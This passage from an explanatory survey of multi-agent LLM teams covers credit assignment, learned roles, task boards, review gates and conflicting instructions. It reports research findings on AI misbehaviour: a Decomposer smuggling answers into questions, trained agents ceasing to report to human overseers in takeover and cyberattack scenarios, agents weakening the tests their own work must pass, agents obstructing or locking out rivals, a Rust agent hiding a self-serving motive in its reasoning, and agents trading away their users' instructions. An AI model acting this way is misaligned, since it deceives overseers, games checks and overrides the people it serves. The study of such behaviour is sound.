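Everything any agent wrote in run *i* gets the credit *A*ᵢ, including the useless parts. If 4 of 16 runs succeed, each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. An irrelevant habit that C shows in every run gets a total credit of 4 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = 0. If the agents check their units in three of the successes and three of the failures, that habit gets 3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 1.5.

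In practice the cancellation is imperfect, and it gets worse with longer runs, more agents and more varied tasks. Zarov and colleagues compensated with large batches, which grew from 200 groups of 16 runs to as many as 900 groups. They mention that the developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided the problem by training only the agent that hands out work, not its helpers.

Equal credit can produce a capable team, but it doesn't reward agents for keeping to their own parts of the task. The Decomposer that learned to slip answers into its questions was also rewarded based only on the final answer.

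### What trained teams learned to do

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play both an organizer and its workers. The organizer writes one tag to hand a sub-question to a worker and another to collect the answer, and it can keep thinking in between. The two ranks were fixed in advance, but the model had to learn what to hand over and when. It first imitated examples from GPT-4o and then trained on the reward

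$$R = R_A + \lambda \cdot \frac{\min(\eta/c,\ \tau)}{\tau}$$

where *R*_A measures accuracy, *η* is the average number of agents at work, *c* is the size of the team and *λ* sets how much parallel work counts. The cap *τ* stops the model from collecting reward just by keeping everyone busy. Organizer and workers shared the credit equally.

In the main task, the model had to find four different ways to reach a target number by arithmetic. It found all four in 89.0% of cases, compared with 68.6% for a model trained to reason in one sequence. In one case, the organizer sent a worker to look for solutions that used multiplication and searched for the others itself. On AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the team matched the 38.7% accuracy of a majority vote over four independent attempts, in 28% fewer sequential steps.

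Avalon-M1 applies equal credit to a much larger organization. A chief executive agent, or CEO, can hire up to eight specialists, write their job descriptions and fire them, and all of them run the same 120-billion-parameter model. Zarov and colleagues trained it on 147 kinds of task with a deadline, which made parallel work worthwhile. The CEO's hiring changed during training, and in different ways for different work:

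| Kind of work | Fewer hires (percentage points) | More hires (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building: −25.8 | Verification: +13.5, lead: +11.5 |
| Business simulations | Building: −4.2, execution: −2.3 | Risk: +5.8 |
| Deep research | Research: −10.9 | Verification: +6.4 |

These titles correspond to changes in the work, unlike the thousands of role names in Dochkina's experiments. The share of organizations in which an agent reviewed a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, the leads mostly built things themselves and made twice as many production tool calls as other specialists.

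The opening plans for software projects changed too. The share that gave each agent its own component, as in the bills project, where one agent writes the reader and another the calculator, fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end. Plans in which one agent builds the program while others test and review it rose from 22% to 49%. These plans make a mix-up between cents and euros less likely, because the same agent writes both the reader and the calculator.

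The benefits are mixed. An organization with eight specialists scored 39.0% on a set of advanced proof problems, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. But on the benchmarks where organizations did better, a single agent made to produce as much text achieved about four fifths of the gain. The organization had a clearer advantage in speed, finishing in about a third of the time. Organizations didn't help on coding benchmarks, although hiring changed most in software. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score fell from 48.3% with one agent to 41.6% with eight specialists.

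It is also unclear how much of the structure the model learned from scratch. The software imposed a CEO, and training penalized organizations that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed. The model had started by imitating another model, GLM-5.2. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this setup and the human examples in the original training data may have shaped the roles.

Pappu and colleagues stored what the team learned as text, without changing the models' parameters. Their Self-Organizing Agent Teams follow strategies that specify who takes part in each phase of a discussion, in what role, and who sees the result. After the team attempted a practice problem, one member read the transcripts and proposed changes, and the team tried the promising ones on five other problems. The team learned from only 15 mathematics problems and kept ten strategies. On a new problem, the team runs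 every strategy, and one member picks the best-supported answer.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy on five mathematics and physics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| One o3-mini performing every part, with about the same computation | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| The full team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 66.7% |

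The full team did better than it would have by always picking the best of its members' separate answers, so some correct answers must have come from the discussion. On one problem, all three models were wrong at first. Then o3-mini contributed the main idea, DeepSeek corrected its counting and Claude checked the result.

The three copies of o3-mini did no better than one o3-mini performing all the parts, so the gain depended on having different models. Some strategies explicitly used the differences between models. DeepSeek's alternative solutions sometimes caught cases that the others missed but also contained errors, so in one strategy DeepSeek proposed these solutions and only the other two models checked them.

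A second team, with three other models, scored 72.8% on knowledge and logic questions, barely above the 72.1% of a single model using similar computation. The team produced a correct answer for 87.9% of the questions but often failed to pick it. Across all eight benchmarks, the teams' gains over their best member were larger where outside models could more easily tell correct from incorrect reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but shared workspaces also helped more when agents could check their own score.

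### Working with strangers

Suppose two teams of two agents each have a convention that always keeps them from taking the same task. In the first team, the agent with the lower number takes the first task and the other takes the last, and the second team does the reverse. If an agent from one team works with an agent from the other, both take the same task every time, whereas they would do so only half the time if each flipped a coin to choose between the two tasks.

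In 2010, Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein gave the name ad hoc teamwork to this problem, in which an agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without a chance to agree on a method beforehand. They proposed measuring this ability by placing an agent in many different teams and comparing the results with those of a rival agent placed in the same teams. Training a team together can make its members worse at working with strangers. In the card game Hanabi, agents that scored almost perfectly with their training partners often did very badly with agents from another training run, because each pair had developed private signals.

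Flint and colleagues found different favorites, which suggests that teams running different language models could have the same trouble. The recent training studies offer less evidence, because their tests of transfer mostly changed the task and kept the teammates. Chi and colleagues' organizer, with copies of itself as workers, solved small Sudoku puzzles it had never trained on. Pappu and colleagues tested their strategies on new benchmarks but kept the same three models.

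Zarov and colleagues put two other models into Avalon-M1's software and ran each one as a whole organization of agents. On average, these models scored 2.7 and 5.2 percentage points lower as organizations than as single agents in the same software, while Avalon-M1 scored 3.6 points higher. An organizational structure that suits a trained team may therefore hurt an untrained one.

Training on a shared reward also didn't make agents more trusting in general. In a separate game, Avalon-M1 agents could choose a safe payoff or a larger one that required most of the group to take the same risk. The share that took the risk fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. Their reasoning showed more doubt about whether the others would join in, but no more selfishness.

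### When a poor split persists

Even a bad convention can last, because no one gains by abandoning it alone. Suppose A always writes the reader and B always writes the calculator. Each takes three hours, but would need only one for the other's part. If A alone switches, the team has two calculators and no reader. They have to switch together, but agents who divide the work by habit have no occasion to discuss switching.

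In the naming game, groups kept a name indefinitely once they had settled on it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used another name. Depending on the model and the name, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to change the convention. Conventions aren't necessarily easier to change in larger groups. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority's influence stayed about as strong or increased slightly as groups went from 20 to 500 agents.

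The dissenters' position in the network matters more. In the network with the most uneven links, Passaro and colleagues needed 3% of the agents to change a convention if they chose the best-connected ones, 16% if they chose at random, and 35% if they chose the least connected. A builder could therefore correct a bad convention through a few well-connected agents, and an attacker could introduce one the same way.

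Training can also get stuck at a division of labor that saves no time. When Chi and colleagues skipped the initial examples, the model learned to hand out sub-questions, but on average only one agent worked at a time.

Agents that can withdraw a commitment are less likely to stay with a bad one. Zou and colleagues gave teams new evidence after the teams had committed to an answer. Of the teams trained only to imitate decisions, 80.0% recovered, compared with 88.5% of those trained with the full method.

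### Reading a learned division

Pappu and colleagues' strategies are the easiest of these to inspect. A supervisor can read that Gemini-2.5-Flash is the final auditor, see why the team introduced that role, and delete it. The organizer in Chi and colleagues' system also records every sub-question it assigns. Both records show only the intended division of labor, so a person still has to check what each agent did.

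*Waggle* gives a supervisor much less to inspect. Zou and colleagues describe phases in which agents recruit others, commit to an answer or reopen a decision, but they added these labels afterward. The model has no corresponding settings that a supervisor could look up or change. Each message is visible, but explaining why 64 agents split the work as they did would require tracing thousands of small decisions.

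Avalon-M1 falls in between. Its agents have job titles, post to named channels and can read one another's full records, which a supervisor could presumably read as well. But during training their reasoning became terser and they grew less likely to report problems to a person. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, none did, but the share of runs with at least one report to an independent inspector fell from 100% early in training to at most 7% from the halfway point on. In a simulated cyberattack, no agent joined the attack, but the share of runs with a report to the human evaluators fell from 77% to zero. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training didn't reward it, and they plan to test rewards for it.

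## Leaders, task boards and approval steps

Avalon-M1's software had a chief executive position before the model had learned to fill it. Organizational scaffolds like this exist independently of the agents in them. If agent A breaks down halfway through the bills project, its half-formed plans are lost, but a new agent can carry on because the lead position, the list of open tasks and the rule that someone must check each change are still in place.

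### Organizations that outlast their members

Researchers had tried many ways of organizing software agents by 2004, when Bryan Horling and Victor Lesser published *A Survey of Multi-Agent Organizational Paradigms*. The table shows five of those they compared.

| Form | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Instructions travel down a tree and results travel up | Copes with large teams | Delays at the top, and one failure can cut off a branch |
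| Coalition | Agents join for one purpose, then separate | Pools abilities when a task needs them | Forming the group may cost more than it gains |
| Federation | A group deals with outsiders through a delegate | Members can come and go easily | The delegate can become a bottleneck |
| Market | Agents buy and sell tasks or resources | Allocates scarce resources well | Agents may collude or lie |
| Matrix | An agent answers to several managers | Groups can share a specialist | Instructions may conflict |

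No form suits every task, and large systems often combine several. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes a mixture for AI research, in which principal investigators compete for computing power through calls, reviews and grants while a person controls the allocation. Gaston and desJardins, in *Social Networks and Multi-agent Organizational Performance*, found that the pattern of connections between agents significantly affects how well the whole organization performs.

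Moise+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier published in 2002, is a way to specify an organization in three parts. The structural part lists the roles, how many agents may hold each, which ones an agent may combine and who has authority over whom. For the bills project, it might require one lead and two writers, and forbid writers from also being reviewers. The functional part breaks the goal into smaller ones without mentioning roles. It might state that the reader and the calculator can proceed in parallel and that the summary comes last. The third part, on obligations, connects the other two by stating which role must or may pursue which goals, and by when.

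With this separation, a builder can add a second bank format to the goals without changing the roles. A prompt such as "You write the calculator. Do not change the reader" mixes all three parts, so changing the plan may require rewriting every agent's prompt.

Electronic institutions are modeled on places like auction houses, whose rules apply to everyone who enters. The builder divides the interaction into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and decides who may send which messages in each. Each agent sends all its messages through a program called a governor, which forwards only those that the rules allow at that moment, so a buyer that hasn't registered can't bid, even if it is programmed to try.

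A governor makes violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, which allows violations but punishes them. Suppose B's code needs a review before it joins the shared program. A repository that uses regimentation rejects the change until it has been reviewed. With enforcement, the repository accepts the unreviewed change, and B loses the right to merge code for a while after a monitor detects the violation.

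Regimentation works only if software can recognize a violation in advance. It also stops justified exceptions, such as an urgent repair while the only reviewer is down. Enforcement can cover rules that take judgment, such as a ban on misleading comments, but the damage comes first. The penalty also has to outweigh the temptation. An agent that compares costs and benefits will break a rule if

$$g > q \cdot f$$

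where *g* is what it gains, *q* is the chance of detection and *f* is the penalty. If skipping the review saves ten minutes, the penalty costs an hour and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is only six minutes, so breaking the rule pays.

Penalties don't work well on language model agents, because an agent whose session ends soon has little to lose, and the next copy won't remember the penalty unless someone writes it down or trains on it. Prevention is better where possible, but builders have to test that it works. Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, report that listing an agent's permitted tools did not enforce its permissions on GitHub, so their setup prompt now tests every restriction.

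Current teams of language model agents mostly use three scaffolds: a lead, a task board, and an approval step that checks work before it is merged. Each does some of the four jobs in a division of labor.

| Job | Lead | Task board | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task | Decides on the parts | Lists parts that someone has defined | None |
| Match parts to agents | Assigns them | Lets workers claim them | None |
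| Manage dependencies | Keeps the order in its own context | Shows which parts are ready, if it records what they depend on | Rejects changes that clash with merged work |
| Join and repair | Combines the results | Lists faults as new tasks | Keeps faulty parts out for someone else to fix |

### A lead who splits and assigns

With A as lead, the bills project goes through four steps:

1. A reads the request and splits it into a reader, a calculator and a summary.
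2. A writes instructions for each part, including anything the helper can't see for itself, such as that amounts are in cents.
3. B and C do the work in their own context windows and report back.
4. A joins the parts, tests the program and returns whatever doesn't work.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers teams of this kind as an experimental feature. According to Anthropic, the helpers can also message one another, and the user can talk to any of them without going through the lead. The documentation lists known limitations in how teams coordinate tasks and shut down.

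The lead becomes a bottleneck once reports arrive faster than it can read them. If each helper reports once an hour and the lead needs two minutes per report, the lead can keep up with 30 helpers. With Martin's 999 helpers, the lead would have had 3.6 seconds per report. The plan can also become outdated, for example if B reports that the bank's file is gone while A is still busy with other reports.

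Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what a lead adds when the team gets no extra computation. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5, alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and the same total budget of tokens. A later revision extended the study from four benchmarks to six. These are the average success rates on five of them:

| Task | One agent | Team with a lead | Peers who debate |
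|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, a lead lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%.

The financial questions split naturally into news and regulation, the company's filings, and its operations. One agent could study each part, and the lead combined their findings. A single agent can complete the sequence of steps for crafting an item in three turns. The lead still divided this task, assigning one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

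Such teams use much of their token budget on coordination. A team with a lead averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. With about 4,800 tokens per attempt, that leaves 173 tokens per turn for the team and 667 for the single agent. The small fixed budget may therefore explain part of the team's disadvantage, and that part might disappear for a builder who can pay for more tokens. Park and colleagues also found that teams did worse when computation was scarce.

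Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow 17.2-fold among agents that work separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead. These figures are estimates, taken from the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not failure rates. Across all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, teams with a lead 46.3% and separate agents 37.0%. Compared with a single agent, separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often, and teams with a lead failed about equally often.

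Leads prevented some mistakes better than others. The rate of omitting something already established fell from at least 15.8% for single agents to 8.3% for agents under a lead. Numerical errors, which include mixing up units such as cents and euros, fell only from at least 20.9% to 18.3%.

The study's best-known rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 94% of the cases on the two added benchmarks, but the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for there being only six benchmarks. A separate finding, that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, was more robust. The office tasks don't fit the 45% rule, since peers did slightly better than a single agent that already solved 62.9% of them.

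A formula based on the study picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out test cases, compared with 54% for a formula that used only the models' ability. The first formula was much worse at predicting success rates on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop it, so a builder with a new kind of task still has to test the different arrangements.

On web research, teams with strong helpers and a weak lead did better than teams with a strong lead and weak helpers, for all three model makers. This runs against the intuition that a builder with only a few strong agents should make one of them the lead. The results for hierarchy were more favorable in *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), where a company-style structure generally beat flat teams on three reasoning benchmarks. It helped most on tasks that benefit from stable skills, controlled information and several layers of checking.

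### A board from which workers take tasks

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started with a task board and equal agents because the right division of a large project wasn't obvious in advance. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that the agents coordinated through a shared file, which they had to lock before claiming a task. They held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because most of them were waiting.

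Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or a complete feature, and work went on for long periods without progress.

Simple lock files were enough to coordinate Carlini's 16 equal agents, perhaps because failing tests gave the agents a steady supply of small, well-defined tasks. A task board can match tasks to agents, but hard tasks get done only if someone posts them and an agent takes them.

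In Cursor's next design, planners explored the code and created tasks. They could also start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers took one task each, finished it and submitted the result without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and any new cycle started fresh. Hundreds of these agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. In another project, agents replaced the framework behind part of Cursor's software in just over three weeks, though the result still needed careful review.

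The change from equal agents to planners and workers came at the same time as new prompts, the judge and the regular fresh starts, and Lin gives no success rates for the two designs on the same project. Lin also thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. The account does show how a board can fail even after its locking problem has been solved. In the newer design, the planners didn't yet wake up when their tasks were finished, so a plan could fall behind the work.

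Jiang and Lysenko tried a task board without planners in what they call a factory, a standing team of coding agents that patches software packages. About 30 agents start on a schedule. Each reads the open issues on GitHub, does one limited task and stops. Its only memory between runs is what is on the board. No agent leads the team, but it isn't role-free, because the agents have standing objectives such as finding bugs.

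Over the 15-day study, the number of changes merged per day rose from 2.2 to about 35. The agents' instructions also changed 16 times, so the rise can't be credited to the task board alone. A day with 69 merged changes cost $1,200, or about $17 per change, excluding automatic testing.

The agents filed 95% of the 704 new issues. Finding bugs is useful, but a team that writes its own task list can look busy without achieving much. Jiang and Lysenko therefore recommend counting only changes that prove correct and reach users. Of the 450 issues that the agents closed as fixed, 425 reached users. At least 7 of these had wrong fixes, so at most 418 meet that standard. That figure should also be adjusted for how much each issue mattered.

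### A gate before work is merged

Before a project accepts a change, software usually runs the tests, and a reviewer reads the change and approves it or asks for a revision. On busy projects, a merge queue then tests each approved change against the latest version of the program, because two changes that work separately can fail together.

The benefit of a gate depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose a program has *n* parts, each is wrong with probability *p*, and the gate catches an error (and someone repairs it) with probability *d*. Then

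$$P(\text{an error remains}) = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If each of the bills program's three parts has a 10% chance of error, the program has a fault 27% of the time without a gate. A gate that catches 80% of errors lowers this to 6%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses similar reasoning to show that, without any checks, a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent doing a single part.

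The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the gate catches every kind of error equally well. Neither assumption holds for copies of one model. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong et al., 2026) points out that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If A wrongly takes the amounts in the bank's file to be in euros, a reviewer that runs the same model may well do the same.

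An approval step can also block too much, as when the Reviewer seldom let its team submit an answer. Cursor first used an "integrator" agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it delayed work more often than it prevented problems. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by approving every change. In Jiang and Lysenko's factory, a second person approved nearly all the merged changes, and one reviewer approved 502 without ever asking for a revision. At least 25 of the 450 fixes (5.6%) were wrong. Most of these broke another case of the same problem, and the rest left part of it unsolved. The automated merge queue rejected 29 failing changes and delayed the others by a median of 26 minutes.

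Reports, mostly from bug-hunting agents, identified 22 of the 25 wrong fixes within a day of merging. The median fix waited 3.9 days for a release. Nobody had designed this delay as a second check, but it left time to correct 14 of the wrong fixes before they reached users, while seven shipped unrepaired.

Agents can also change the checks that their work must pass. In the same factory, they wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic checks, and 7 of these made a check less strict. They also moved the slow tests to the night to speed up testing, so some faults appeared only after merging. People reviewed the changes, and Jiang and Lysenko found no sign that the agents were trying to make their own work look better. But a team that adjusts its own tests can raise its measured success without improving the product, so Jiang and Lysenko propose judging such a team with tests that its agents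 can't edit.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Proofs written in the programming language Lean go through an unusually reliable approval step, because a computer checks all of the reasoning. It rejects a wrong proof of a correctly stated theorem, however many agents worked on it. The two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem are good examples of coordination, but they make it look easier than it is in work without such a reliable check.

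In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version of the proof, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project, and work from those attempts makes up only about 7% of the final proof, not counting standard code.

The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, the collaborative proof platform that supplied the shared dependency graph. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could search the graph for unproved pieces that were ready, so the graph served as a task board that also managed dependencies. The platform kept statements and proofs in separate files so that many agents could work without editing the same file. It also stored a plain-language description of each statement, which let agents find and reuse existing results.

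The researcher Tianyi Peng gave occasional instructions, such as to finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. These instructions influenced which parts of a huge graph came first, but Peng didn't assign the work. In a smaller project, agents on three personal subscriptions worked entirely through Prove2Me and took three days to prove Vinogradov's theorem, which concerns sums of three primes.

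The team of one lead and 999 helpers repeated the Fermat proof in November without Prove2Me or a researcher. According to Martin, it received the following in advance:

- 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way), each with a one-line description
- the definitions that these statements use
- 47 smaller results that the first project had already proved
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof
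- the ranks of lead and helper

During the run, the software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

| | First project | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Dependency graph and a researcher | A lead and a general-purpose database |

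The rerun had a newer model, a head start and a different structure, so the comparison can't show which of these made it faster. The 59 milestones mattered a lot, because choosing good intermediate goals is one of the hardest parts of splitting a proof. But the team still had plenty of work to do, since there were 999 helpers for 60 statements, or about 17 per statement, and the prompt included no guidance on how to divide the work further.

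One lead could hardly have directed 999 helpers by message. The agents claimed tasks in a shared database, which also held their notes and records of finished work and could handle simultaneous updates from all of them. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. In earlier tests, about 100 agents shared one machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Shortages like these may explain some apparent failures of teamwork at this scale.

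### Whether better models need less structure

Mollick (2026) had expected organizing agents to take as much careful design as building a company, but now argues in *The Dot and the Swarm* that it is another case of the "bitter lesson", the repeated finding in AI that more computation and learning beat hand-written rules. The main example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and finished in 88 hours. OpenAI set the goals, put the agents into a few groups and changed their direction once, while its coding agent Codex passed the best ideas from group to group.

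That is little structure for so many agents, but the groups and the passing of ideas may have been important. Separate groups can follow different lines of thought for longer, and a relay lets them share what works. In a much smaller trial, Mollick asked Codex for article ideas, and it started three agents. When the request described three teams in a few sentences, Codex started thirteen. A short outline from the user changed how the system organized itself, though Mollick doesn't compare the quality of the results.

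The strongest recent evidence that structure still helps comes from Lattimer and colleagues, who gave GPT-6.1 Sol the 23 hardest problems in a research-level mathematics set. Independent agents solved about 8 (35%), a team of four solved about 13 (57%), and an organization that worked in phases solved about 18 (78%). The phases were a response to what they call idea basins, in which agents settle on one line of reasoning and stay there. The system first looks for alternatives, then has a team check each promising answer. With so few problems, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the independent agents and the phased organization is large, and all three groups used the same model.

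In another test, they arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and gained up to 13 percentage points. Researchers who study human organizations call this contingency theory. It may also explain why a chief-executive prompt made so little difference to Anthropic's game-building groups, whose task may not have needed a leader.

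Better models may also build structure for themselves. During training, Avalon-M1 moved away from plans that gave each agent its own component. The change carried over to three coding benchmarks outside its training, where the share of such plans fell from 62% to 17%. Zarov and colleagues compare the plans that replaced them to the "surgical team" that the computer scientist Fred Brooks recommended for programmers, in which one person does the central work and specialists support it. Training also pushed the teams to hire, so the model didn't choose this organization entirely on its own. But the result suggests that a capable model may need fewer instructions about structure and still use a good deal of it.

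Mollick's argument is most convincing for the instructions that builders write in advance, such as who does which part and in what order, and weaker for shared records and checks. A better model can plan a proof without help, but it can't track what 999 other agents have finished unless they record it. Martin's team worked without the researcher and the purpose-built graph but kept the database and Lean.

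## Teams whose information or instructions conflict

When agents divide work, each ends up with information the others lack. Agent A might read the bank's file format while B reads the flatmates' messages about who pays for what. A decision that depends on both can then go wrong even though the team as a whole has all the facts. Conflicting instructions rarely arise in the bills project, where one user wants one program, but they would if A, B and C each worked for a different flatmate.

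### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists study the first problem with the hidden-profile task, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. In this task, the facts known to every member of a group favor a wrong option. Each member also has a fact that no other member has, and together these private facts favor the right option. Nobody knows which facts the others have.

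*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and a second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. None of these four facts alone rules out a destination. Together they suggest that the bridge will flood and the tunnel is blocked, which leaves only the driveway to North Hill.

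Anthropic gave groups of four Claude agents tasks of this kind, with two options each, on subjects such as hiring and buying property. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. The other models did worse than picking at random would have, because the shared facts favor the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

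Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 65 tasks and 15 older models from four companies. Groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Human groups also did worse on the three tasks where people were tested, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither model size nor individual reasoning ability reliably predicted how well a group performed. Both may be right, because Anthropic's results mostly show one model far ahead of the rest rather than a steady increase.

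A group could fail because its agents don't mention their private facts, or because they can't put the facts together. Li and colleagues separated the two causes on 18 tasks:

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With an agent that summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| In two stages, exchange and then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

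The last row shows that the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but they didn't share those facts with each other. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, raising their score on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. The duty to inform teammates doesn't help much here either, because an agent first has to suspect that the others don't know its fact.

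Forced disclosure is easy when each agent has a short list of facts. But a coding agent that has read forty files can't paste them all into a message without losing the context savings that were one reason to use several agents. The two-stage discussion is more practical. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. All agents follow the same instructions, so a team without assigned roles can use this method.

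Assigning one agent to disagree is less dependable. A single dissenter raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Extending discussion beyond 15 rounds didn't help GPT-4.1. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven, though the tasks differed between group sizes.

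All these remedies assume that the facts are true. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that solving one problem tends to make the other worse, because an agent that trusts its teammates more will listen to the liar as well as to the one member with the decisive fact.

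Sharing true information also doesn't stop identical agents from all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services without seeing one another's choices. One service could finish six jobs, and the other could finish two. A shared record showed that the larger service was working again, and in one condition with Claude Haiku, all nine agents chose it in all 24 trials. They completed six jobs per trial, while a coordinated team could have completed eight.

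### Three instructions for one program

Mediratta and colleagues gave coding agents conflicting tasks that always had a solution satisfying both users. Anthropic tested a conflict with no such solution. It told three copies of a model, each on its own virtual machine, to port the same Python program to another language. One had to use Rust, one Go and one TypeScript, and each started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

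With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were hindering them on purpose, and they obstructed one another's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: truces, in which all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict; settlements by force, in which one agent shut the others out; runs in which all but one agent gave up; and runs that were never settled.

Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time. Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unsettled when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic categorized runs only by how they ended, so it counted some Mythos runs as truces even though an agent had first shut the others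 out before reversing this and making peace.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) cautions against treating the 98% figure as a forecast for real systems, because the researchers created the conflict and gave every agent full control of the shared machine. The experiment still shows what agents may accept as a solution when nobody has told them how to settle a conflict.

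In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead compared the program's performance in the three languages and agreed to keep the best-performing version. The Rust agent expected Rust to win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing the measure for that reason. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, gave up the program gracefully and dropped their own users' instructions.

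The contest stopped the fighting, but *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the delegation failed because two of the three users lost what they had asked for in a bargain they had no part in. That seems right, though at least two users would have been disappointed anyway, since they wanted three different languages for one program. The problem is that the agents made the choice themselves, using a speed test that may have had nothing to do with the users' reasons. For example, a user may want TypeScript because the company's programmers know it. The TypeScript agent had no authority to trade that preference away, and its user might have learned of the trade only on finding the program written in Rust.

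### One agent per user, or one for everybody

Real users' requests compete more often than they contradict each other outright. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents 77 scenarios in which several people want something from the same limited resource and a sensible compromise exists; 74 of them make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. Either a single coordinator serves all the users, or each user has a separate agent, with or without a way to send messages.

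The scenarios are set in four environments. Researchers share a token budget for overnight jobs, programmers share the machines that test their changes before a release, patients share a clinic's full calendar, and friends share a food order or a booking. The table gives results for the first three, with Claude Opus 5 before the slash and Sonnet 5 after it.

| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user, with messages |
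|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
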